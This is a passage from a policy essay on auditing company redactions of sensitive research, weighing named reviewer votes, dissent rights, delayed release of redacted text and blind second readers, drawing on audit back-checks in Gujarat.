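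If the company picks the panel, publishing each reviewer's vote would show it who usually approves, and it could invite those reviewers again. Named votes are safer when someone else picks the panel. Otherwise the panel could publish the vote count and the reasons without names.

A single reviewer has no vote on publication, but could be guaranteed the right to say "I disagree". This statement reveals nothing about a pathogen or a trade secret, so a company would find it hard to block on safety grounds. Readers would see a refusal instead of an ambiguous silence, which raises the figure in the example from 42 to 87 per cent.

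The right would sometimes hurt an innocent company. Of the 275 redactions that the strict reviewer refuses, 35 are justified, and their companies can't defend themselves by publishing the redacted text. Letting such a company ask for a second opinion would be fair, as long as an outside body chooses the second reviewer and publishes both answers. Otherwise, the company just gets another chance at an approval.

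### Later release and second readers

Publishing redacted passages after the danger has passed would let anyone check the reviewer's judgement, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. It would also show how often a reviewer's approvals turn out to be wrong, which is the figure readers most need and don't have.

A fairly small number of releases would be informative. Suppose a company later releases 20 approved redactions, chosen at random, and all prove to have been justified. This would happen about 18 per cent of the time with the strict reviewer in the example, and about 0.2 per cent of the time with the lenient one. Such a record would therefore be strong evidence that the reviewer wasn't lenient, but a company could ruin the test by choosing which 20 to release.

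Release has less effect on a reviewer's incentives if it comes late. In the reformed system in Gujarat, the typical back-check happened 10 days after the audit, and the results soon affected what the auditor earned. A reviewer who expects a passage to stay hidden for ten years has much less reason to worry about its release. Trade secrets and repaired software flaws may stop being sensitive soon enough for release to work. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never be safe to publish, so later release would leave out the redactions that the public is least able to judge.

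An outside body could send a random fifth of a reviewer's decisions on redacted passages to a second vetted expert, who would judge each passage without knowing the first reviewer's answer. The body would then publish how often the two agreed. This would expose a few more people to hazardous material, and it would need the company's consent or a law. But auditors in Gujarat worked under a similar check, knowing that one in five of their readings would be measured again without knowing which ones, and the audit system that included it passed far fewer violations.
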